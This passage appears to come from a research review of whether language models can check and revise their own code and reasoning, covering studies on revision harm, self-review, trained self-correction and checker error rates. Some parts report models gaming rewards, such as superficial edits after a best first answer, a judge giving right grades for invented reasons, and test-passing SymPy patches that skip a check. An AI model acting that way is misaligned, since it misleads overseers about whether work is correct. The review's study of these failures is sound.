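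*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) compared revision with fresh attempts in code models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. After eight tries, fresh attempts had the highest success rate for the two smaller models and did about as well as the best alternative for the largest. Real test feedback was no better than a placebo. Merely showing the smaller models their own failed program lowered their success rates by six to seven percentage points.

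Larger models may make better use of error messages. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) fed execution errors back to seven models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that allowing up to five attempts improved every model's pass rate. The error messages may not explain the gain, because any procedure with five attempts should beat a single answer if it can stop at a success. Testing their effect would require comparing the gain with that from five fresh attempts, as *Try Again, Don't Look Back* did for its small models.

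### Harm when the user asks for changes

Studies that begin with failing programs can't measure harm to correct ones. *CodeChat-Eval* (Guo, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues, 2026) addressed this by imitating a developer who asks for a series of improvements. Each model first wrote a solution to one of 542 short Python exercises, then carried out nine requests such as adding comments, using a list comprehension or avoiding recursion. None of the requests should have changed what the program did, so the original tests still applied.

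Correctness fell for all eight models. GPT-5 lost 20% of its initial accuracy on HumanEval and 27% on the similar MBPP benchmark, while Llama 3.1 8B lost more than two-thirds on each. Requests to change how a program worked internally, such as by replacing one data structure with another, did the most harm. They broke between 7% and 34% of correct programs, depending on the model.

No model repaired more than 12.6% of its failing programs, which is unsurprising because the requests concerned style and structure and never mentioned a fault. The model also had to change something on nearly every turn, so the experiment is closer to the forced revisions of Gao and colleagues than to revision by an agent that can decide to stop. Still, it shows that a stronger model can break correct code through a sequence of ordinary requests, without outdated feedback or a missing task description.

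Revisions can also keep fixing some checks and breaking others while the average score barely changes, which a developer who looks only at the average could easily miss. In *Does Fixing Break Security? (2026)*, models repeatedly repaired the configuration files that set up servers and networks. The average share of checks passed reached 83.1% after three revisions and 83.4% after four, then fell to 82.6%. Yet checks that had passed kept failing in later revisions, at an overall rate of 24.8% per revision, and only 36.6% of them were later restored.

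### Agents in late 2026

Most of these rates come from models that were small or already a year or more old. Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) provide the best evidence on newer models in *Termination Lag*. They let coding agents work on real bug reports without interference, saved the code after every step, and later ran each distinct version against the benchmark's hidden tests. Their models included OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, neither of which is its developer's strongest.

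The table covers runs that produced a correct version at some point. SWE-bench Verified has 500 Python bug reports, the multilingual set covers nine programming languages, and SWE-bench Pro contains harder tasks.

| Model and benchmark | Stayed correct | Broke, then recovered | Ended wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, Verified | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, Verified | 96% | 3% | 1% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, Multilingual | 82% | 10% | 8% |
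| Laguna-XS.2, Verified | 84% | 11% | 5% |
| Laguna-XS.2, Multilingual | 61% | 31% | 8% |
| Seed-OSS-36B, Pro | 79% | 17% | 4% |

In the forced-revision study, about 19% of the runs that had found a correct program with current traces ended with a wrong one. For the newer models here, the figure is between 1% and 8%. This may be because they make fewer edits after finding a correct program, not necessarily because they edit more carefully. After GPT-6 Luna first had a correct version, 55% of its remaining steps in successful runs went to running tests and other checks, and only 5% to editing the source code.

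In successful runs by Claude Haiku 5.5, a median of 54% of the steps came after the first correct version of the code. The agent couldn't see the hidden tests, so it couldn't know that it had finished.

The work an agent does after its own tests pass is sometimes useful. Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Done, But Still Working* by running Qwen3.6-27B inside two agent programs. In the runs that a stopping rule would have ended, one program changed the code after a passing test about 40% of the time, and the other about 10%. Stopping would have lowered accuracy by 2.8 percentage points in the first program and 0.3 in the second, so the later changes repaired more than they broke. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the later changes broke more than they repaired, and stopping early helped.

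In late 2026, the effect is therefore still positive for some models and negative for others, even when agents can run tests. None of these experiments gives both α and β for the strongest current models, such as Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. The percentages from Cim and colleagues apply to whole runs, which may contain any number of edits, so they can't go directly into the break-even formula. Their method could supply both rates, though, because it tests every version.

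## Can a model check its own reasoning?

A coding agent can usually run tests, but most reasoning problems don't come with any. The obvious substitute is to have the model check its own answer for mistakes and decide whether to revise it. If this self-review were reliable, verification would need no external feedback, and a developer could verify further by calling the model again.

A model may be able to check its own reasoning because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. For example, solving a cubic equation takes some skill, but substituting a proposed root takes only arithmetic. But the model checks its answer with the same knowledge and tendencies that produced it, so if it misread the question the first time, it may well misread it again.

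### The first tests

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested self-review on the models of the time. Each model answered a question, wrote a review of its answer, and then answered again with the review as input. The models received no outside information during this process. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K's grade-school math problems and on a multiple-choice test of common sense.

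| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, mathematics | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, mathematics | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| Llama 2 70B, mathematics | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |
| Llama 2 70B, common sense | 64.0% | 37.5% | 36.5% |

The wrong options in the common-sense test often look relevant to the question, and Huang and colleagues suspect that asking GPT-3.5 to review its answer biased it towards one of them. The wording of the review prompt made some difference, but none of the wordings they tried improved accuracy. GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy on the mathematics problems fell from 91.5% to 88.0% when the prompt asked it to report serious problems, and only to 91.0% when the prompt asked it to verify its answer and explain.

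Earlier papers reported large improvements from self-correction, but two used the answer key to decide when to stop. With the key, GPT-3.5's common-sense accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.7%, because the loop never changed a correct answer and each rejection ruled out an option. Another paper put more informative instructions in the review prompt than in the initial prompt. On its constrained writing task, self-correction raised the score from 44.0 to 67.0. But a better initial prompt raised the score to 81.8 without self-correction, and adding self-correction then lowered it to 75.1.

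Huang and colleagues also tested debate, in which several copies of a model criticise one another's answers. On GSM8K, a debate that used nine responses reached 83.0% accuracy, compared with 76.7% for a single response and 88.2% for a majority vote over nine responses.

These models and their scores are obsolete. The paper is still a useful guide to reading newer results, because gains from an answer key, a better prompt or a few extra samples can still look like self-correction.

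### Few errors to fix, many answers to lose

By 2026 the evidence was more mixed. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* had 29 open models reconsider their answers on GSM8K, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a text) and Corr2Cause (questions about cause and effect). Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause. In the remaining 43 of the 82 cases, accuracy stayed the same or rose, sometimes by a large amount.

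Two of the cases show how much the change in accuracy depends on the starting accuracy. Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K and Llama 3.1 70B on BoolQ each corrected 35% of their wrong answers. The 8B model changed 19% of its right answers to wrong ones, compared with 5% for the 70B model. Yet the 8B model's accuracy rose by 25.5 percentage points, while the 70B model's fell by 1.1. This is because the 8B model started with 1,089 wrong answers and only 230 right ones, while the 70B model started with 349 wrong and 2,921 right.

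However, the small model's gain may be weak evidence that it can check its own reasoning. Its starting accuracy of 17% is far below what it can achieve when it writes out its working, so the second pass may just have given it another chance to work through the problem.

Reviewing its own answers can lower an accurate model's score, because it has far more right answers to spoil than errors to fix. Phi-4-reasoning-plus got 1,220 of the 1,319 GSM8K problems right at first. On review it fixed 27 of its 99 errors (27%) but changed 31 right answers (2.5%) to wrong ones, a net loss of four. About half of its first attempts hit a limit of 1,024 reasoning tokens, so it might do better with a higher limit.

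A reviewer can also avoid harm by approving everything, so a low harm rate alone doesn't show that it reviews well. OLMo-3-7B answered only 533 of the same problems correctly. The program told it to reply KEEP or CHANGE and kept the answer if the reply was unclear. After the review, the model had the same 533 right answers, with no repairs and no losses.

Pressing the model to change its mind doesn't help either. When 11 models reconsidered the same BoolQ answers under five different instructions, average accuracy fell with all five. It fell least with the neutral instruction. The extra changes made under more forceful instructions turned more right answers wrong than wrong answers right.

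Review by a stronger model can also introduce more errors than it fixes. In *Guarded Repair for Harm-Aware Post-hoc Replacement of LLM Mathematical Reasoning* (Xia, 2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved all but 58 of the GSM8K problems. Replacing every answer with one from the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro fixed 13 errors but broke 47 correct answers, lowering accuracy from 95.6% to 93.0%. Xia got better results by keeping the original answer unless predefined rules, such as an arithmetic check, supported the new one. This fixed 17 errors and broke no correct answers in the main run, though it broke a few in repeat runs.

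### Looking in the right place

A self-review can fail because it checks the wrong thing. *When Self-Verification Hurts* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studied questions about company reports, where a model often finds the right figure but attaches it to the wrong year or accounting item. In one example, two values from a table were swapped in the draft answer. The reviewing model confirmed that both numbers appeared in the report but did not correct the swap.

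To measure partial repairs, researchers divided each correct answer into requirements, the facts that a complete answer has to state. Three open models then repaired their own drafts in five ways.

| Method | Model calls per question | Missed requirements recovered | Met requirements damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One general review | 1 | 8.1% | 6.7% |
| Three general reviews, then a vote | 3 | 9.8% | 5.5% |
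| Separate questions answered from the evidence (CoVe) | 4 | 11.7% | 4.8% |
| Minimal edits where a claim conflicts with the evidence (RARR) | 3.58 | 13.8% | 2.4% |
| Calibrated repair (CAR) | 1.54 | 14.6% | 2.1% |

By the break-even formula, a general review with these rates is worthwhile only for a draft that misses at least 45% of its requirements. Adding two reviews and a vote recovered 1.7 points more and damaged 1.2 points less. Calibrated repair did much better with about half as many calls, so most of the improvement further down the table didn't come from reviewing more often.

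Guo and colleagues propose a method called calibrated repair. The model first looks for signs of five broad types of error, and the program uses them to estimate how much of the draft is wrong. If the estimate is below the break-even point, the draft stays as it is. Otherwise, the program gives the model a relation to check and the place to look, and allows it to change only that part. In tests that removed one component at a time, pointing to the evidence and limiting the edit contributed most.

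This is still a model checking a model's work, but the program learned which checks are effective from 910 to 6,251 calibration questions per benchmark, each with its correct requirements. RARR needs no calibration set and performed nearly as well, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from small edits tied to specific evidence.

### A model's diagnosis against fixed rules

*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (Vaccarino, La Malfa et al., 2026) compared a model's diagnosis of its own work with one from a conventional program. The model translated a problem from English into a formal language for logic, constraint solving or planning, and a solver then worked out the answer. The solver is reliable, but if the translation leaves out a constraint, it will solve a different problem without reporting an error.

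Four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote specifications for five benchmarks. In the self-review condition, each model looked for errors in its own specification and then rewrote it. The alternative, DRAGO, applied fixed rules. For example, it compared the number of objects in the text with the number in the specification, and it used the solver to test whether the premises contradicted one another. If DRAGO found a fault, it described the fault to the model, which proposed a rewrite. DRAGO kept the rewrite only if the rewrite ran and the rules found less wrong with it than with the previous version.

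Self-review introduced errors into 1,006 of 8,559 correct specifications (11.8%), while DRAGO did so in 110 of 8,528 (1.3%). DRAGO raised average accuracy by 12.9 percentage points over the first drafts, and self-review raised it by about 4.2. On the planning benchmark, self-review lowered Sonnet's accuracy from 79.7% to 70.3%.

Even the 4.2-point gain overstates the benefit of self-review. It comes mainly from the constraint problems, where many first drafts failed to run and the model could use the solver's error messages to fix them. Across those benchmarks, accuracy rose by an average of about 12.6 points in the self-review condition, compared with 10.7 points from repairing only the drafts that failed to run, without self-review.

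DRAGO also has an acceptance test that rejects rewrites its rules don't support, so its comparison with self-review measures more than diagnosis. Vaccarino and colleagues tested the two effects separately. Giving self-review the same acceptance test improved its accuracy by only 1.1 points on average, and DRAGO stayed ahead by 7.1. Removing the test from DRAGO lowered its accuracy by 0.9 to 5.1 points, depending on the formal language. Better diagnosis therefore explains most of the difference in accuracy, but the acceptance test accounts for much of DRAGO's low rate of damage.

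Across 5,020 logic specifications written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, self-review reported a fault in every wrong specification, but also in 90.6% of the correct ones. The model's diagnosis was therefore of little use for deciding which specifications needed work. The rules flagged 95.3% of the wrong specifications and 42.6% of the correct ones. These were still many false alarms, and the acceptance test had to stop the bad rewrites that followed. It rejected 94.6% of the rewrites that would have broken a correct answer.

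Repeated sampling improved accuracy only slightly on these problems. When the two Claude models wrote three logic specifications per problem and a program picked one, accuracy rose from 78.6% to 80.0%. Always picking the best of the three would have given 81.3%, while DRAGO reached 88.8%. On the harder logic benchmark, Sonnet's three attempts disagreed on only 7 of 500 problems, so it nearly always repeated its mistakes.

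Someone has to write the rules for each formal language, though, and a specification that omits a requirement may still run cleanly and violate none of them. Where no such rules exist, as with an essay, a developer may have only a model's judgement to rely on, so it matters whether training can improve that judgement.

### Training a model to correct itself

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang et al., 2024) showed that a model can be trained to check its own reasoning. Before this training, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 52.6% on competition mathematics problems at its first attempt and 41.4% after reconsidering its answers. It corrected about 10% of its wrong answers but changed 30% of its right answers to wrong ones.

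Showing the model examples of good corrections was not enough. In one variant, the model learned from its own successful corrections and then changed even more correct answers to wrong ones than before. Adding examples in which a correct answer stayed unchanged helped, but in another variant it taught the model never to change anything. Ordinary reinforcement learning had a similar weakness, because the model could earn its reward by giving its best possible answer first and then making superficial edits.

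The method that worked, SCoRe, trains the model in two stages. Stage one rewards correct second answers while keeping first answers close to the original model's, so that there are still mistakes to correct. Stage two rewards both answers and adds a bonus for improving from the first to the second. After training, accuracy was 60.0% on the first answer and 64.4% on the second. The repair rate rose to 14.5% and the harm rate fell to 2.3%, which raised the break-even accuracy from 24% to 86%.

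Both versions of the model made exactly two attempts, so repetition can't explain the change. Most of the change came from leaving right answers alone, although the model also corrected more wrong ones. General improvement at mathematics doesn't explain it either, because a model trained only on first answers scored 61.8% at first and 59.4% after reconsidering.

More rounds of revision added little. Over ten attempts, the trained model improved slightly after the second and then levelled off, while the original model never regained the accuracy of its first answer. But training made revision a better use of computing power. With 32 answers per problem, voting over independent attempts raised accuracy by 7.4 points, compared with 10.5 points when half of the answers were corrections.

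SCoRe needs no answer key when someone uses the model, but it relied on one for rewards throughout training. In that sense, outside verification had already happened on other problems.

### Rechecking during long reasoning

Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, and they spend much of it reconsidering earlier steps. They do this more as reinforcement learning progresses. These models are far better at mathematics than their predecessors, but the rechecking is not necessarily the reason.

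In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had four open reasoning models solve problems from four mathematics datasets and used GPT-5 to label each step of the working. Often a third or more of the steps reflected on earlier ones. For Qwen3-8B, between 40% and 58% of these reflections rechecked an earlier result, and most of the others changed the approach. About 85% to 95% of the rechecks confirmed the result. The models reflected most on MATH, which is easier than the AIME, so reflection was not concentrated on the harder problems.

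A high rate of confirmation doesn't by itself show that the checking is bad. If nine out of ten intermediate results are right, a perfect checker will also confirm nine out of ten. At these rates, a solution with twenty rechecks would still include one to three corrections, any of which might make the final answer correct. The labels don't show how many errors the rechecks missed, which would be a better measure of the model's judgement.

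Long and colleagues obtained better evidence by interrupting some of the rechecks. They collected past rechecks and recorded whether each had found an error. When a model began a new recheck, a program looked up similar past cases. If those had rarely found an error, the program inserted a short instruction to move on. This reduced the number of tokens by up to 20.3% with about the same accuracy.

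Much of the rechecking was therefore unnecessary, though not all of it, since the program allowed the more promising checks and never interrupted a change of approach. Any benefit these models get from checking themselves comes from a minority of well-placed checks, and most of the others are wasted computation.

### Two hundred answers and fifty checks of each

*Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, 2025) describes a method in which repetition did contribute. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered each question 200 times and then checked its own answers, up to 50 times each. In each check, the model rewrote the answer as a theorem with supporting lemmas and proofs, then searched it for errors. The program averaged the verdicts for each answer and submitted the answer with the highest score. If the leading scores were close, the model compared those answers in pairs, looking at the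 points where they differed.

| Method | AIME 2024 (15 questions) | MATH (500) | LiveBench mathematics (200) | LiveBench reasoning (140) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 1 | 426 | 104 | 63 |
| Majority vote over 200 | 4 | 460 | 118 | 75 |
| Majority vote over 1,000 | 3 | 460 | 120 | 73 |
| Self-verification of 200 | 8 | 467 | 135 | 97 |

Each figure comes from a single run, and the AIME results cover only fifteen questions, but the advantage over voting appears in all four columns. On one AIME problem, 124 of the 200 attempts gave the answer 1 and only one gave the correct answer, 601, so voting could not have found it. The correct attempt received an average score of 98%, while the highest-scoring wrong answer got 76%.

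The 200 attempts included the rare correct answer, and the judge selected it. Both were needed, and 800 further votes did not help. Zhao and colleagues also found that selection became more accurate as the number of attempts grew, even when the candidates already included a correct answer. They think a larger pool is more likely to contain a correct answer with clear and complete reasoning, which is easier to verify.

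The comparisons also mattered, since self-verification without them scored 457 on MATH, slightly below the vote. A model often overlooks an error when it reads a single answer, but it can use a disagreement between two answers to find where the error might be.

Simply asking a model to check an answer works much less well. Zhao and colleagues collected difficult cases from their experiments and tried them on other models with a plain prompt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised only 22.5% of the wrong answers, about what random guessing would achieve. Taking the majority of five verdicts lowered this to 17.5%, but raised the stronger o1-preview from 68.8% to 79.4%. As with votes on answers, repetition helps only if the model is usually right, and makes the results worse if it is usually wrong.

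This may also explain why the small Qwen models in *Sample More, Reflect Less* did worse when they judged their own attempts than when the most common answer was picked. They were weaker judges, and they didn't run fifty structured checks on each answer. Few users could afford those checks, since the full procedure cost about $650 per AIME question at the prices of the time.

### Provers that grade their own proofs

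A proof in ordinary language usually has no short final answer to compare or vote on, so it is a harder test of self-review. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) found that a model not trained as a judge tended to declare its own proofs correct, even when a separate verifier easily found flaws in them. The model could repair a proof once the verifier had pointed out the problem.

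Shao and colleagues first trained a model to judge proofs. Mathematicians graded a set of proofs as complete (1), sound with minor errors or omissions (0.5) or fundamentally flawed (0), and the judge earned a reward for matching their grades. It could still earn the full reward by giving a bad proof the right grade for invented reasons. To prevent this, Shao and colleagues trained a second model to check whether the faults in each of the judge's reports were real. The second model's average rating of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the judge's grades remained just as accurate.

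Next, the prover learned to write a proof and then assess it. The proof's grade counted for 76% of the reward and the quality of the self-assessment for 24%. A prover that submits a flawed proof and rates it as perfect gets 0. If it describes the flaw accurately, it gets up to 0.24, and a correct proof with an accurate assessment gets 1. The prover therefore gets the highest reward by finding and fixing its errors before submitting the proof.

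Later, repeated runs of the model replaced some of the experts' grading. The judge examined each new proof many times, and other runs checked whether the faults it reported were real. If these checks confirmed enough of the reports, the proof received the low grade, and if they found no real fault, it counted as correct. In the last two rounds of training, these automatic grades replaced human ones entirely. But the procedure depended on a judge that had already learned from mathematicians how to identify faults.

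The finished model wrote and judged all the proofs itself. For the hardest problems, it started with 64 proofs, examined each one 64 times, and revised the best until one passed all 64 examinations or 16 rounds had passed. According to expert graders, it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. When it failed to solve a problem, it could usually identify what was wrong with its proofs.

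This is the best evidence that a model can verify its own reasoning, since the model had no answer key or proof checker while it worked. It used an enormous amount of repetition, but repetition would have helped the untrained prover little, because a model that accepts its first flawed proof doesn't go on to write another.

### Work without an agreed standard

Mathematicians largely agree on whether a proof is valid, so a judge can be trained on their grades. Much professional work has no such agreed standard. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, describe tests built from the regular work of the research group Epoch AI, such as graphic design and planning research projects. They graded the results by the standards they apply to people. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest average scores, at 65%.

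*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), a follow-up with newer models, found that none of six models met the standard for an employee. These tests graded the models' work, not their judgement of it. But if a model falls short partly because it misjudges what a good draft is, generating more drafts won't solve the problem as long as the same model chooses among them.

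Self-review can also be too harsh or too lenient. In the logic experiments, the models found fault with nearly everything, while the untrained prover tended to approve its own flawed proofs. A developer who relies on self-review therefore has to measure its errors on the kind of work the model will review.

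## When the checker makes mistakes

A program can keep sampling until a checker accepts an answer. If the checker is perfect, even a small chance of success on each attempt becomes near certainty after enough attempts. But test suites and model judges accept some wrong answers, and each extra attempt is another chance for a wrong answer to pass.

Let *p* be the probability that an attempt is correct, *a* the checker's false acceptance rate and *r* its false rejection rate. On each attempt, the checker accepts a correct answer with probability *p*(1 − *r*) and a wrong one with probability (1 − *p*)*a*. Otherwise it rejects the answer and the program starts again with the same odds, so earlier rejections on a problem don't change which sort of answer eventually gets through. The probability that an accepted answer is correct is therefore

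*p*(1 − *r*) / [*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*a*]

The number of attempts doesn't appear in this formula. The table applies it to two checkers that never reject a correct answer.

| Chance that an attempt is correct | *a* = 5%: accepted answers that are correct | *a* = 5%: average attempts until acceptance | *a* = 1%: accepted answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 1.9 | 99% |
| 20% | 83% | 4.2 | 96% |
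| 5% | 51% | 10 | 84% |
| 1% | 17% | 17 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 20 | 9% |
| 0% | 0% | 20 | 0% |

A checker with a 5% false acceptance rate is dependable on problems the model usually solves but unreliable on problems it almost never solves. Acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by (1 − *r*)/*a*, where *r* is the false rejection rate and *a* is the false acceptance rate. If the checker never rejects a correct answer, this factor is 20. Even odds then become 20 to 1, but odds of 1 to 99 become only 20 to 99, or about a 17% chance that the accepted answer is correct.

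Wrong acceptances also make the search look efficient. If each attempt has a 1% chance of being correct (*p* = 1%), a program with a perfect checker needs 100 attempts on average. With a checker that accepts 5% of wrong answers, it stops after an average of 17, but five times out of six the answer it accepts is wrong. If the model can't solve the problem at all, the chance of accepting a wrong answer within 100 attempts is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99%.

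Retrying still helps. At *p* = 5%, a program that submits its only attempt is right 5% of the time, while one that makes up to 100 attempts with this checker is right 51% of the time. The other 49% of its submissions are wrong answers that the checker accepted. Iyengar (2026) shows in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* that, with a limit of *N* attempts, the chance of submitting a correct answer is the share in the formula multiplied by the chance that the checker accepts any attempt. It therefore rises with *N* and levels off at that share. Iyengar also proves that this chance is at most *N* × *a* lower than it would be with a checker that never accepts wrong answers. With ten attempts and a false acceptance rate of 0.1%, the reduction is at most one percentage point, so the ceiling matters only for longer searches.

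Small errors also add up when a task has many steps. Zhao and colleagues showed that a perfect checker at each step lets a chain of any length succeed with a constant amount of work per step. Suppose instead that the model gets each step right 95% of the time and the checker accepts 5% of wrong steps. Only 0.26% of accepted steps are then wrong, but a chain of a thousand steps has just a 7% chance of containing no error.

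### Trading attempts for strictness

Many checkers produce a score instead of a pass or fail, and the developer chooses how high a score an answer needs. A higher threshold rejects more wrong answers but also more correct ones, so the program needs more attempts to get an accepted answer. Suppose 5% of attempts are correct (*p* = 5%), and a stricter threshold lowers the false acceptance rate from 5% to 0.5% but also rejects half the correct answers. The share of accepted answers that are correct then rises from 51% to 84%, and the average number of attempts rises from 10 to 34.

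Extra attempts can therefore improve reliability, as long as a stricter threshold keeps removing wrong answers faster than correct ones. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) derive the limit of this improvement in *ROC-n-reroll*. An ROC curve plots the share of correct answers that a checker accepts against the share of wrong ones it accepts, over all thresholds. With unlimited computing power, accuracy depends on the slope of this curve at its strictest end. If some wrong answers score as well as the best correct ones, the slope there is finite, and accuracy stays below 100% no matter how strict the threshold becomes.

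The same limit applies to best-of-*n*, which submits the highest-scoring answer from a fixed number of attempts. Retrying until an answer scores above a threshold usually reaches a given accuracy with fewer attempts, because the program can stop early.

A developer can't tell from four or eight attempts how far accuracy will eventually rise, because accuracy depends on how the checker treats ordinary answers when attempts are few, but on the rare answers it scores highest when there are many. Dorner and colleagues prove that two checkers can give identical accuracy up to any chosen number of attempts, after which one goes on to perfect accuracy while the other stops improving. When a small Qwen model answered a grade-school problem, they similarly found that different checkers performed alike at first and then diverged.

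A strict checker is also harmful when the agent cannot retry. In data that Iyengar analysed, a coding agent solved 32.5% of its SWE-bench Verified tasks in one run. This fell to 25.1% when the agent's patch was submitted only if a model judge gave it at least a 50% chance of being right, because the judge rejected correct patches and the agent had no second attempt.

### Weak models with unlimited retries

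Stroebl and colleagues asked whether a weak model with a test suite and unlimited retries could replace a strong model. They used short Python exercises from the HumanEval and MBPP benchmarks, and the tests supplied with each exercise served as the checker. They then ran the accepted programs against HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which contain many more tests, to decide whether they were really correct. If they had used only the original tests for this step, every accepted program would have counted as correct.

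Each model wrote at least 200 programs per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task. With unlimited retries, a model's accuracy is the share of its accepted programs that also pass the fuller tests. This share was lower for weaker models, and for many of them it was below the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o, the strongest model in the study. More retries couldn't have closed that gap, because the same share of accepted programs would still have been wrong.

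The accepted wrong programs contained ordinary bugs. One exercise asks for the positive numbers in a list, and a model's solution also rounded them down to whole numbers. This solution passed because the original tests used only whole numbers. Another solution sorted a list of number words but dropped any repeats, and a third gave the right answers but ran too slowly on large inputs. The code in accepted wrong programs also met instructions about naming, comments and line length less well than the code in correct programs.

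Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks, fewer than 90% of the accepted programs were correct. Better tests would therefore raise the ceiling for weak models. People wrote the tests in this study, but a developer with a new task may have to rely on model-written tests, which can reject correct programs as well as accept wrong ones.

Iyengar reanalysed the same programs and found that the original HumanEval tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, but 31% of those by GPT-4o. A strong model's mistakes tend to be subtle, so tests are less likely to catch them. A larger share of strong models' accepted programs are still correct, because these models write so few wrong ones. If a strong model is right 85% of the time and the tests accept 31% of its errors, about 95% of its accepted programs are correct. If a weak model is right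 10% of the time and the tests accept 1.5% of its errors, the figure is about 88%.

The false acceptance rate thus depends on both the checker and the model, so a developer who switches to a better model has to measure it again. If the checker gives scores, adjusting its threshold can remove the difference between models, but a pass-or-fail test suite has no threshold to adjust. At a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models accepted more wrong answers from a larger Llama model than from a smaller one. After Iyengar reset the thresholds so that 90% of each model's correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 accepted more wrong answers from the larger model.

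### How many attempts are worthwhile

So far, a wrong answer has counted the same as no answer. In practice, a bug that reaches customers can cost far more than a correct program saves. Stroebl and colleagues assigned a reward of 1 to each correct program, a penalty to each wrong program that was accepted, and 0 if no program passed. They calculated the average reward for every limit from 1 to 200 attempts, assuming computing power was free.

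With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models tested. With a high enough penalty, the best limit was zero, meaning a developer would do better not to use the model. With low penalties, the best limit was much higher for some models. As attempts increased, the share of accepted programs that were wrong rose steeply for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradually for Code Llama. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference.

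Every attempt on a given task has the same chance of success, but, as with coverage, the easy tasks drop out early, so later attempts are mostly at hard ones. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with an example based on Llama 3.1 8B, in which 58% of tasks are easy, with an 87% chance of success per attempt, and the rest are hard, with a 13% chance. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of wrong ones. The table is calculated from these numbers.

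| Attempt | Chance that the task is hard, if all earlier attempts failed the tests | Chance that a program accepted on this attempt is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 84% |
| 2 | 83% | 58% |
| 3 | 97% | 42% |

If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the developer should stop after two attempts, because if the first two fail the check and the third passes, the third is more likely to be wrong than right.

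*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports the same pattern in mathematics. Human experts who checked accepted solutions found more wrong ones among problems that had needed more attempts to get a first acceptance. Model judges checking the same solutions underestimated this effect. The paper's formula gives a rough estimate of its size. If an answer passes only once in *N* attempts, the probability that it is wrong is (1 − *p*)*aN*, where *p* is the chance that an attempt is correct and *a* is the false acceptance rate. For a hard problem with a 1% false acceptance rate, an answer that first passes on the fiftieth attempt has roughly an even chance of being wrong.

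The number of rejected attempts is therefore evidence about whether the accepted one is correct. A reviewer who is told that a program passed all its tests should trust it less if forty earlier versions failed, but coding tools don't necessarily report how many did.

### Patches that pass and are wrong

Tests for real software are also incomplete. SWE-bench grades a patch by running only the test files that the project's developers changed when they fixed the bug. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) ran the rest of each project's tests on patches by three coding agents. Of the patches that had passed SWE-bench's tests, 7.8% failed these additional tests.

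They then looked for errors that even the full suites missed. For each remaining patch, a language model wrote tests intended to pass with either the patch or the developers' own fix and fail with the other. These tests exposed a difference in behaviour for 29.6% of the patches. A difference isn't always an error, since a bug report may allow several solutions. The researchers examined 77 of these patches by hand and judged 28.6% certainly incorrect. Altogether, they estimate that about 11% of passing patches were wrong, which inflated the agents' scores by about six percentage points.

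One of the wrong patches was for SymPy, a Python library for algebra. SymPy rejects points with imaginary coordinates, but a bug made it reject ordinary points too when a certain setting was off. The developers fixed how it recognised imaginary numbers. The agent's patch instead skipped the check whenever the setting was off. Ordinary points worked again and the tests passed, but SymPy would now accept points with imaginary coordinates.

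Maintainers expect more from a patch than an absence of proven errors. The research organisation METR (2026) found that maintainers would not merge about half of the test-passing patches that agents from mid-2024 to late 2025 wrote for SWE-bench Verified, even after adjusting for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, four developers reviewed 296 contributions, and many rejections were for code that didn't work properly, not for style. METR cautions that the agents, unlike human contributors, had no chance to respond to reviewers' comments, so the result doesn't establish a limit on their ability.

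*SWE-ABS* (2026) describes a way to strengthen such tests automatically. It first identifies the code a fix affects and writes tests for any part the existing ones never run. It then creates plausible but wrong patches that pass all the tests so far, and adds tests that reject them. The new tests also have to accept correct solutions that differ from the official one, which is hard to guarantee. OpenAI points out that tests taken from real projects can reject valid solutions, because developers wrote them to confirm one specific change.

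Retries can also make an overly strict checker dangerous. Suppose a test requires an exact error message that the task description never mentions. Almost every correct program fails, so *r* is close to 1 and the share of accepted programs that are correct approaches zero. A system that samples until something passes may then reject dozens of good solutions and submit a bad one that happens to contain the required message.

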